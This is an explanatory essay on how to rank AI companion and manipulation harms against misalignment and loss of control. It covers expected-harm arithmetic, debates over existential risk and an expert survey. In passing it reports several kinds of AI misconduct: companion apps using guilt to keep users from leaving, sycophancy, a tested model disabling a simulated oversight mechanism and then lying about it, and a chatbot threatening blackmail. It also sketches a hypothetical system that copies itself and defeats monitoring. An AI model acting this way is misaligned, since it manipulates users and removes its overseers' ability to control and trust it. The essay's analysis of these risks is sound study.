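# Ranking AI Risks: Companion and Manipulation Harms against Misalignment and Loss of Control

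## The risks being ranked and what a ranking must decide

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of AI experts ranked overreliance on AI 8th of 24 risks by concern and 20th by severity. This category includes emotional dependence on chatbots.

Governments, companies and researchers rank AI risks because they have limited money, staff and time, and must decide which dangers to test for, regulate and study first. They often sort the risks into tiers, which determine how much attention, testing or legal duty each risk receives. One disagreement is over whether harms from chatbot relationships and manipulation belong in a lower tier than the danger that AI systems will escape human control. Some people who work on AI risk put the chatbot harms lower because an escape could kill or disempower far more people. Others reply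 that chatbots are already hurting people. In a public dispute in 2023 over present and future harms, some people also claimed that worry about one kind of risk draws attention away from the other.

### The terms

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies build products for this purpose, such as Replika, but a general assistant like ChatGPT also counts when a user treats it as a friend. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) likewise count any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended.

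Companion harm is injury to a user that arises from such a relationship, for example dependence, isolation, a reinforced delusion or encouragement of self-harm. Knox and colleagues reproduce a Reddit post from about 2022 in which a Replika user felt negligent for having created a companion whose existence depended on their conversations, and worried about what would happen to it if the conversations stopped. The user was clearly distressed, but Knox and colleagues count people as harmed only if they are worse off overall than they would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. A lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night might have been just as lonely without it. Emotional reliance means depending on a chatbot for emotional needs to the point that it damages the person's wellbeing, other relationships or obligations.

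Manipulation means changing what people believe or do by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning. Knox and colleagues cite reports of companions that responded to a user's plan to delete their account with messages about being hurt or afraid, which work on guilt. Persuasion can instead rely on reasons and evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes a conversation in which GPT-4 told a believer in a 9/11 conspiracy theory that steel loses about half its strength at 650 degrees Celsius, so it need not melt for a tower to fall. The report adds that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends. A related term is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

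Harms on both sides of the dispute can involve manipulation. A companion app can use it to hold a lonely user's attention, a fraudster can use it to extract money, and an AI system that had escaped oversight could use it to keep people from intervening.

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its designers or users did not intend. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, though nobody was hurt. Misalignment is a possible cause of injuries rather than an injury in itself, which makes it awkward to rank in the same list as companion harm.

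Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost, or not at all. Nobody has recorded such a case. In a hypothetical one, a system copies itself to computers its operators cannot reach, defeats the monitoring software and keeps acting despite every attempt to shut it down.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common and clear definition of loss of control, either in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that much existing work never explains what control is. The definition affects what counts as a case. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".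 A company that could not reliably steer one of its models for a weekend would arguably meet that definition, but not the stricter one used by Bengio and colleagues, who also distinguish a passive form, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that human control weakens without any system resisting it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks.

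Catastrophic harm is harm above a stated threshold, but thresholds vary widely. Chin's examples are several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss, with equivalents for harms such as the collapse of democracy. They contrast this with a forecasting tournament that used 800 million deaths. If terrorists used AI to engineer a pathogen that killed five million people, Chin and Saeri and colleagues would count it as a catastrophe, but it would fall well below the tournament's threshold.

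An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives a permanent dystopian society as an example in which people survive. A catastrophe is existential only if humanity cannot recover from it. The Black Death killed 200 million people by the paper's figure, but it was not existential because humanity recovered.

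### The choices behind a ranking

Chin cites a list of eleven dimensions that describe AI harms, including geographic scale and recurrence. The ranking of companion harm against loss of control depends mostly on six choices.

A probability estimate has to specify the outcome it refers to. A chatbot relationship will almost certainly harm somebody this year, but such relationships are much less likely to cause a million deaths. Loss of control is ambiguous in the same way, since a brief failure of oversight is far more likely than a permanent one. The breadth of a category also matters, because harm in a broad category is more likely than harm in any one of its parts. Saeri and colleagues' overreliance category, for example, includes both emotional dependence and misplaced trust in AI during a medical emergency.

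Severity needs a unit. Knox and colleagues' list of companion harms runs from reduced emotional wellbeing and poorer human relationships to death. Someone who counts only deaths gives loneliness no weight at all, while someone who includes loneliness has to decide how much of it equals a death. There is also a decision to make between the typical outcome and the worst one. Expected harm combines them: multiply the probability of each outcome by its severity, then add up the results. With outcomes numbered 1, 2 and so on, probability *p* and severity *s*, that is

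expected harm = *p*₁ × *s*₁ + *p*₂ × *s*₂ + …

Ranking risks by the number of people affected can give a different order than ranking them by the severity of the injury. If one in a thousand of 50 million companion users became seriously dependent, 50,000 people would be harmed, but most would be alive and able to recover. Chin also distinguishes risks that fall mostly on the people involved in an activity from risks that extend to outsiders. Companion harm falls mainly on users and then on their families, while loss of control could affect people who had never used an AI system. Someone ranking these risks may want to give extra weight to victims who had no part in the activity, or to children, some of whom use companions.

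A ranking must also set a time horizon. Saeri and colleagues asked about the five years to 2030. A horizon that short covers most of what is already happening but leaves out whatever more capable systems might do in the 2030s and after. A longer horizon includes those systems but makes the estimates much less reliable.

A ranking that considers reversibility must specify for whom a harm is reversible. A dependent user may recover, and a company can redesign or withdraw its product, but a bereaved family's loss is final. Extinction would be final for everyone and would also prevent anyone from learning from the mistake.

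These five choices all concern the size of a danger. The remaining choice is whether to rank dangers or to rank efforts by the good that the next hour or dollar of work would do. The two lists can differ a great deal. Another researcher may achieve little on a huge danger that nobody knows how to reduce, but a lot on a moderate one that takes little time or money to reduce. The number of people already at work matters too, since they will usually have taken the easiest steps. Saeri and colleagues state that they ranked risks by perceived danger, without a cost-benefit analysis of addressing each one. They add that a catastrophic risk with no effective remedy might call for a different response, such as a moratorium on the most advanced development. Their list, like any list of dangers, therefore doesn't directly show where to spend money.

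An example with invented figures shows how much the ranking depends on these choices. Suppose that companion harm causes 500 deaths a year, and that loss of control would kill 10 million people and has a probability of 1 in 10,000 within five years and 1 in 100 within thirty. Suppose also that another $10 million of work would prevent 20% of the companion deaths but remove only 1% of the danger from loss of control. Each row of the table changes one choice from the row above it.

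| Choice | Companion harm | Loss of control | Ranked first |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Starting point: expected deaths over 5 years | 2,500 | 1,000 | Companion harm |
| Time horizon: 30 years instead of 5 | 15,000 | 100,000 | Loss of control |
| Efforts instead of dangers: expected deaths that the next $10 million would prevent | 3,000 | 1,000 | Companion harm |
| Reversibility: a death counts ten times if control is never regained | 3,000 | 10,000 | Loss of control |

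The ranking changes three times even though the assumptions about the world stay the same. Two people could agree on every fact in the example and still rank the risks differently. In practice, people also disagree about the facts.

### How the evidence differs

Companion harms involve widely used products, named victims and lawsuits. Bengio and colleagues report that some companion apps have tens of millions of users. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, reports that the company denies ChatGPT caused the death and points to misuse of the product and to suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. Other families have since sued, including the mother in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. On 16 October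 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old. The other two allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026).

These are allegations, and the Raine case shows why harm is hard to prove. Chat logs can establish what a user and a chatbot wrote to each other, but not, by themselves, what would have happened without the chatbot. Knox and colleagues' definition of harm requires that comparison. Bengio and colleagues, who reviewed evidence published before December 2025, found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health condition. They also cite research in which people with existing vulnerabilities used AI more heavily. This pattern could make chatbots look more harmful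 than they are, or it could mean that the people most at risk are also the most exposed.

Catastrophic loss of control has no victims to count. The case for taking it seriously rests on arguments that go back to Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, on tests of models, and on smaller incidents. Bengio and colleagues ask whether systems have the capabilities to undermine control, whether they have a propensity to use those capabilities that way, and whether people deploy them where they could do damage. Most tests address the first two questions. In one test, researchers told a model to achieve a goal "at all costs", and it disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done. In one incident, an early version of a leading chatbot threatened a user with blackmail and hacking. The output was unintended, but nobody lost control of the system. How far such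 episodes foreshadow something worse is disputed, and expert judgments of catastrophic loss of control range from implausible to likely enough to warrant serious attention.

The lack of a loss-of-control catastrophe so far is weak evidence in either direction, since there would be no record yet if the danger did not exist or if it depended on capabilities still in development. The record of companion harms is incomplete for a different reason. Bereaved families bring lawsuits, but people who have slowly lost touch with their friends seldom do, so court files are a poor guide to how common the milder injuries are.

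People on both sides of the ranking dispute draw on six kinds of evidence:

- Expected-harm arguments show what follows from a given set of probabilities and severities. The probabilities themselves have to come from somewhere else.
- Expert surveys record what informed people believe at a particular date and how widely they disagree. For an event without precedent, that belief may be the only number available, and there is no track record to check it against.
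- Experiments on users can show that a chatbot caused a change in mood or belief, because researchers decide at random who talks to it. They cannot ethically provoke the gravest injuries, and those injuries are too rare to appear in most samples. Experiments on models show what a system does in a situation that researchers constructed, which may or may not resemble its behaviour elsewhere.
- Usage records can show how often signs of dependence or distress appear among users, and case reports show in detail how one person came to harm or how one safeguard failed. Neither shows what would have happened otherwise, and a contained failure gives no direct measure of the odds of an uncontained one.
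- Company and legal documents reveal how institutions have ranked the risks and what duties they attach to each. An institution can of course rank them badly, and some risks get a rule because they are easy to write a rule for.
- Studies of public attention can test whether concern, news coverage or money moves away from one risk when the other gains it. They have no bearing on which risk is larger.

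## Expected-harm arguments for putting loss of control first, and the objections

The usual argument for ranking loss of control above companion harm is that loss of control could kill so many people that its expected harm is larger even if its probability is small.

Take an invented example. A companion harm kills 1,000 people a year for ten years, or 10,000 in all, and everybody agrees that it will happen. Over the same ten years there is some probability *p* that AI systems escape control and kill all 8 billion people alive. The expected deaths are equal when

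*p* × 8,000,000,000 = 10,000

which gives a break-even probability of 1.25 in a million. Above that figure, loss of control is the larger expected harm. Someone who put the probability of the catastrophe at only 1 in 100,000 would expect 80,000 deaths from it, eight times as many as from the companion harm.

The result depends heavily on how many people the catastrophe kills.

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Break-even probability over ten years |
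|---|---:|
| 8 billion | 0.000125% |
| 800 million | 0.00125% |
| 100 million | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 1% |

If loss of control would cause extinction, almost any probability that people seriously defend is enough to rank it first. If it would instead kill a million people, well-informed people could easily disagree about whether the probability is high enough. The calculation also treats the two harms as separate, although some people argue that companion harms make loss of control more likely.

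### Counting future people, or only people alive now

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), counts people who do not exist yet, which makes the potential loss much larger. He grades risks by scope (how many people they affect), severity and probability, and existential risks rank highest on the first two.

Bostrom assumes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time, which allows for 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Cutting the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. In the invented example, the break-even probability would fall from 1.25 in a million to one in a trillion.

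He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the step from peace to 99% is the greater loss. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was much greater, because it would end human history, which might otherwise last a billion years.

The argument depends on the contestable assumptions that a life has the same value whenever it is lived and whether or not the person already exists, and that the values of different lives add up. Someone who sees no loss in a happy person never coming into existence will reject the figure of 10¹⁶. Bostrom offers only a rule of thumb, maxipok, under which people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes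 even this rule, and argues that many other interventions rival existential risk reduction for people who care most about the long-term future.

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the appeal to future generations demands too much. A government that followed it consistently would cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for minuscule reductions in existential risk, and voters would not accept this. Applied to chatbots, the same reasoning would leave no money for addressing companion harms as long as more spending could reduce the risk of extinction even slightly.

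They argue instead from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the method that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people and consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The package costs less than $400 billion over ten years and lowers the probability of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
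2. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe, if it happens, is at least 5 in 9. The package therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which across 330 million people comes to 181,500 expected lives.
3. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $7 million or more. It gets this figure from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. At $7 million each, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
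4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share alone is worth $517 billion, so the case for spending to reduce catastrophic risk doesn't depend on counting benefits to future generations.

The weakest number is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley don't derive it from data. They ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit present evidence, and find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. They also describe their estimates for AI as the most speculative of the three. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemise, and their result for the whole package could hold even if the AI portion were useless.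 By the same arithmetic, $10 billion spent on AI would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That is a small reduction, but nobody has a way to check whether a research programme has achieved it.

### Tiny probabilities

It is hard to make a rule out of the common feeling that a tiny chance of an enormous loss should not dictate what society does. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why with the story of a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years at 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than a 1 in 10²¹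 chance of working, and the person dies that night.

Each trade looked good, but together they were a disaster. Beckstead and Thomas call someone who accepts all of them reckless, because that person would give up any certain good for even a tiny chance of a large enough one. Someone who stops partway is timid, because at that point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

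One way to avoid recklessness is to ignore every outcome whose probability falls below some threshold, but an outcome's probability depends on how finely one describes it. If AI systems could escape control in a thousand different ways, each with a probability of 1 in a million, a person who ignored each way separately would ignore a total risk of about 1 in 1,000. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by discounting only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, but the revised rule is still timid.

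They illustrate the drawback of timidity with a raffle. A machine has a 10% chance of being switched on, and saves 1,000 lives if it is. Engineers offer a new version that saves 10,000 lives, except that it malfunctions in 1% of the cases where it runs and saves only 999. This is plainly an improvement. The next version normally saves 100,000 and saves 998 when it malfunctions. After a thousand such improvements, a malfunction saves nobody, so the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an unimaginable number of people. A timid person may have to say that this is no better than the original 10% chance of saving 1,000.

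The paradox is a bigger problem for Bostrom's version of the argument than for the version that counts only living people. Recklessness arises only when the stakes can grow without limit. Bostrom's largest estimate, which allows for minds running on computers, is 10⁵² lives, so a catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 10⁴⁰ would outrank the companion harm in the example. If only people now alive count, at most 8 billion lives can be lost, and the break-even probability cannot fall below 1.25 in a million.

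Most defenders of the expected-harm argument don't think the probability is tiny. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who put existential risk from advanced AI at 10% over a century. Anyone who accepts a figure near that can make the argument without relying on a tiny probability.

The worry returns when a funder considers a particular project. A single research grant might change the probability of catastrophe by less than one in a million, and so will almost certainly save nobody. In road safety, equally small changes in risk add up across people. A rule that lowers the risk of death by one in a million for each of 330 million Americans will save roughly 330 of them. Work on loss of control offers no such reliability, because the catastrophe either happens or it doesn't. The best answer is that many grants together might shift the probability noticeably, and a funder who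 dismissed each one as negligible would give up their combined effect. That answer assumes that the combined effort works, which Shulman and Thornley could only judge plausible.

### Probabilities that nobody can measure

The newsletter Big Technology argued in 2026 that the risk of AI killing humanity is "completely unquantifiable" and that the percentages AI company employees offer are "guesswork". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes a similar view from Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, who called the claim that AI systems could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Both objections have a point, since the event has no precedent.

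Uncertainty about whether a danger exists doesn't make its probability small. Bostrom gives the example of someone outside a cave who can't tell whether there is a hungry lion inside, and so has good reason to stay out. Bostrom also argues that when an analysis yields a very low probability, most of the danger may lie in the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose a careful study puts the probability of extinction at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the study is seriously flawed, and the probability is 1 in 1,000 if it is. The overall probability is then about 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the study's figure and eight times the break-even point in the example.

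A critic who ranks companion harm first by expected deaths has to believe that the probability of extinction is below 1.25 in a million. This is far more precise than "very unlikely", and it is hard to reconcile with the view that nobody can quantify the risk. Big Technology doesn't make this claim, and says it would be unwise to discount the fears completely.

Still, uncertainty alone cannot establish the ranking. The 1% and the 1 in 1,000 in the lion-style calculation are also guesses, and similar guesses could make almost any imaginable disaster look urgent. The argument from magnitude is a reason to collect evidence about what AI systems can do and tend to do, but only that evidence can distinguish loss of control from an arbitrary imagined disaster.

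Two longstanding critics of environmental doomsaying, writing in Breakthrough Journal in 2026, reject extinction as the standard for judging AI safety and ask for plausible pathways to catastrophe instead. They discuss a 2025 study in which RAND, an American research organisation, ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, although the deaths could still run to hundreds of millions or even billions. Dropping extinction as the standard doesn't weaken the argument from magnitude much, because at 100 million deaths the break-even probability in the example is still only 1 in 10,000.

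The essay's stronger objection is that the danger lies mainly in what people will do with AI. If a government used an AI system to start a war, the deaths would not count as loss of control, because the system would have done what its operators wanted. Someone who attributes most of the probability of catastrophe to human misuse rather than to escaping systems may therefore accept the expected-harm arithmetic and still rank loss of control lower.

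### The value of an averted extinction

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the estimate of severity in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). He accepts, for the sake of argument, that future people count fully and that expected value is the right measure, but points out that Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives will exist only if humanity survives another ten million centuries. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep extinction risk below about two in a million in every century. Yet many people who prioritize existential risk put it at 15 to 20% for this century alone. If the risk stayed at 20%, humanity would have about an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries and a negligible chance of surviving a hundred.

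In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad develops the point with a simple model taken from Ord. Each century of human life has a value *v*, and each century carries the same extinction risk *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) / *r*

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand. Now suppose that people reduce the risk in this century by a fraction *f* and leave later centuries as they were. Humanity's chance of getting through the century rises by *fr*, and getting through it is worth *v*/*r*, so the gain is

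*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

If every century has the same value and carries the same extinction risk, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving it from 20% to 10% is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century, because the same danger returns in the next. More optimistic assumptions raise the value of reducing risk, but they raise it most when the risk is low. If the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from the present, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 present centuries when the risk is 20%, and 49,950 when it is 0.2%. The gain is smaller at 20% because a higher risk of extinction gives people less reason to expect a long future.

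People who put loss of control first can defend their ranking by arguing that the present is unusually dangerous and that risk will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and finds little support for it. Richard Yetter Chappell replies, in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, that people should take a high-stakes possibility seriously unless they can rule out its assumptions, even if they think those assumptions are probably mistaken. A 1% chance that humanity will become safe and go on to produce 10¹⁶ lives still amounts to 10¹⁴ expected lives. This reply is strong against a critic who merely doubts the hypothesis, but it has less force for anyone who distrusts arguments in which a small credence in a vast number decides the conclusion.

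The dispute affects the ranking less than one would expect from its numbers. Suppose 10 billion people live in each century, so a century contains 10¹² years of life, and take the pessimistic risk of 20% per century. Extinction now would then mean losing the equivalent of five centuries, or 5 × 10¹² life-years. If each of the 10,000 companion deaths means losing 40 years of life, the total loss is 400,000 life-years. The break-even probability of extinction is then about 8 in 100 million. This is far above the one in a trillion implied by Bostrom's figure, but below the 1.25 in a million from counting only living people.

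Thorstad's criticism matters more for spending decisions. He re-examines an estimate of what it costs to save a life-year by preventing engineered pandemics, and adds the other dangers that could end humanity anyway. With a total risk of 20% per century, the cost under one set of assumptions rises from $18–$50 to $7,100–$20,000. The best global health programmes save a life-year for about $100. A similar correction applies to AI, since humanity could survive an AI takeover attempt and still be wiped out by a pandemic a century later.

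### Present victims and injuries short of death

All of these calculations assume that only the total amount of harm matters. Thorstad lists several objections to that assumption without developing them, including people's rights, limits on adding up claims across persons, and present duties such as reparation. These objections apply to ranking AI risks, since a company whose chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself has a duty to fix the chatbot and can't discharge that duty by paying for research on extinction.

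The duty is real, but it supports a narrower conclusion than some critics want. Safeguards protect future victims, who cannot yet be identified, whether the harm comes from companion products or a catastrophe. People also have a complaint against a company that exposes them, without their agreement, to the danger of a system that might escape control. But companion harm already has some victims, and bereaved families and dependent users can ask the company that made the product for compensation or treatment now.

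Limits on adding up different people's claims affect the ranking more directly. Some philosophers deny that many small risks to different people can outweigh a large risk to one person. They would compare the risks each person faces. If the hypothetical companion harm falls on 50 million users, each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying from it over the decade, and loss of control is the greater threat to that user only if its probability is above 1 in 5,000. That is 160 times the original break-even point. If all the deaths occur among a million especially vulnerable users, each of them faces a 1% risk, and the threshold rises to 1%. On this approach, loss of control can still come first, but only for someone who thinks it is a substantial possibility within ten years.

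The most common companion harms are probably isolation, dependence and distress. Health economists would measure them in quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health, and a year at half that quality counts as half a QALY. Suppose that, besides the 10,000 deaths, companion chatbots leave 5 million people so isolated that each loses a tenth of a QALY in every one of the ten years. That adds 5 million QALYs to the 400,000 lost through death, making the total companion harm 13.5 times as large as the harm from deaths alone.

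If extinction takes 40 years of life from each of 8 billion people, the break-even probability rises only to about 17 in a million. For a catastrophe that kills 1 million people, it rises from 1% to 13.5%. Isolation can therefore outrank a smaller catastrophe, but to outrank extinction it would have to be far more widespread or severe than in this example. A fair count would also have to include the non-fatal harms of losing control. Bostrom treats humanity surviving in a permanently dismal condition as a loss comparable to extinction, even if no one dies.

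Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) may not measure some losses. A person who discovers that a companion app has manipulated her for a year may feel wronged even if she was cheerful throughout. Those who believe that manipulation is wrong in itself can support a separate rule against it, like the law against fraud, without claiming that it outweighs a catastrophe.

### Where the next dollar does most good

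Even if loss of control is the greater danger, the next dollar may do more good elsewhere. People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will help most, compare problems by three factors:

- Importance is the good that would come from solving a given share of the problem.
- Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve.
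- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that one more dollar would bring. A grant of $1 million adds 10% to a field with $10 million but only 0.1% to a field with $1 billion.

Multiplying the three gives the good done per extra dollar. The argument from magnitude establishes only the first factor.

Return to the invented example and suppose that a new safeguard halves the companion harm, which saves 5,000 lives over the decade. To match it, a measure against an extinction-level loss of control would have to lower the probability by

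5,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.625 in a million

How hard that is depends on how large the danger is at the start. The table shows what share of it the measure would have to remove.

| Starting probability over ten years | If the catastrophe kills 8 billion | If it kills 1 million |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0.000625% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.00625% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.625% | Cannot match |
| 1 in a million | 62.5% | Cannot match |

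Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% needs to believe only that a research programme removes about one part in 160,000 of that risk for it to do as much good as one successful safeguard. If the risk is instead a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people, the programme would have to cut it in half.

Cost matters just as much. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate, their $400 billion package would save at least 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 per life. They think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would lower the cost to $16,000 per life. A safeguard that saved 5,000 chatbot users would therefore be better value than the package if it cost less than $400 million on the cautious estimate, or less than $80 million on the more realistic one. The comparison is rough, because the package is mostly about pandemics and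 its best components would do better than the average. But it does show that spending can pass a cost-benefit test by a wide margin and still be worse value than a cheap repair to a product. Outside AI, malaria nets can save a life for about $5,000, according to an estimate from the charity evaluator GiveWell that Thorstad cites. The safeguard would have to cost less than $25 million to be better value than the nets.

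Companion harm is in some ways a more practical target because progress is easier to measure. A company can change how its chatbot responds to a suicidal user and see within weeks whether dangerous replies have become rarer. Researchers working on loss of control cannot observe a fall in its probability from 1% to 0.9%, so they may spend years on methods that don't help. But a company may resist a safeguard that makes users spend less time with its product, and pressuring it from outside also costs money.

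A funder might start with companion harm because the first safeguards against it are cheap. Once those are in place, she could sensibly move to loss of control without changing her mind about which danger is greater.

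## Expert surveys and the scales they use

The probabilities in the expected-harm argument often come from expert surveys. Most of these surveys treat AI as a single danger, so they don't help rank companion harm against loss of control. Saeri and colleagues asked one panel the same questions about overreliance, misalignment and 22 other risks, so their study comes closest to a direct comparison.

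### The panel and its answers

In a Delphi study, researchers question the same experts several times and show them one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds, so the experts can correct misunderstandings and change their minds. Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 people in 37 countries. Each had worked on AI risk for at least two years or published at least three substantial pieces about it. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

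The 24 risks come from the AI Risk Repository, an MIT project that sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, governments and organisations carry on as before and add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

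| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
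| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Dangerous capabilities are abilities that could cause mass harm, such as deception, cyberattack and self-copying, whether a criminal uses them or the system goes wrong by itself. Competitive dynamics means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. False information covers falsehoods that AI systems produce or spread inadvertently, not propaganda. The order of the five means little because their averages differ by at most 0.05 points and the intervals overlap.

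Misalignment is outside the top five. The experts estimated that pragmatic mitigations would lower its chance of catastrophe by 8 percentage points to 9%, so the business-as-usual figure must be about 17%. They thought safeguards would roughly halve that chance, a similar proportion to that for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks.

This fall is hard to interpret because Saeri and colleagues didn't specify the safeguards, and each expert imagined a different set. One expert wrote that much of the reduction in misalignment risk would come from slowing AI progress and from forcing AI companies to adopt measures such as basic internal security. Many people would say that a slowdown goes beyond pragmatic mitigation. Another expected the mitigations to reduce the risk only "by a relatively small amount". Saeri and colleagues add that a risk with a higher starting figure has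 more room to fall, so the 8-point fall is poor evidence that misalignment is easy to fix.

Overreliance ranked 20th by severity, near the bottom of the list, but the panel still gave it, like every other risk, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with mitigations. A catastrophe meant damage on the scale of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy.

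### Why overreliance ranks higher by concern

For the ranking by concern, every expert saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that worried them most over the same five years. If they had spread their choices evenly, 12.5% of them would have chosen each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared reality (21.6% each). Only about a quarter of the panel chose even the leading risks, so overreliance ranked eighth with far less than majority support.

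The two rankings also come from different groups of people. Experts rated severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise, so 111 rated overreliance and 125 rated misalignment. The 161 panel members who did not rate the severity of overreliance could still name it as a top concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate risks outside their own field. A cybersecurity specialist who has read news reports of suicides linked to chatbots could well do so. Comparing the concern votes of the 111 with those of the rest of the panel would help test this.

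Saeri and colleagues also suggest that experts may care about harms that the severity scale doesn't fully capture. The scale gives good reason to believe this. It describes each level of harm in ten columns: bodily injury and death, infrastructure damage, property damage, environmental damage, financial loss, hateful or malicious material, discrimination, rights violations, the erosion of democracy, and privacy breaches.

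None of these covers psychological harm, although Saeri and colleagues say they wanted a scale that would. An expert who believed chatbots would leave millions of people lonely and dependent had no obvious place to record that belief. The nearest entry is probably "moderate to severe injuries, no loss of life", level 2 in the physical column.

The rule for combining harms makes the omission worse. When a risk could cause several types of harm, MIT FutureTech, which ran the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied. One to 99 deaths count as level 3, so if an expert expects a single suicide, the score is already at least 3, and 5 million isolated people would not raise it.

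Saeri and colleagues recognised a similar problem with the welfare of AI systems, another risk on their list. The scale had no column for harm to an AI, so they left that risk out of their main charts and warned readers not to take its low ratings to mean it was unimportant. Overreliance has the same problem to a lesser degree, because some of its harms do fit the columns, but they kept it in the ranking without a comparable warning.

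The concern question let experts consider any factors they liked. One expert who chose overreliance said they had looked for risks that were "less preventable, structurally embedded, and potentially irreversible". They argued that the habit of handing decisions to AI grows unnoticed and becomes very hard to undo once institutions depend on it. The same expert also chose dangerous capabilities, placing the two risks in the same tier even though one ranked first by severity and the other 20th.

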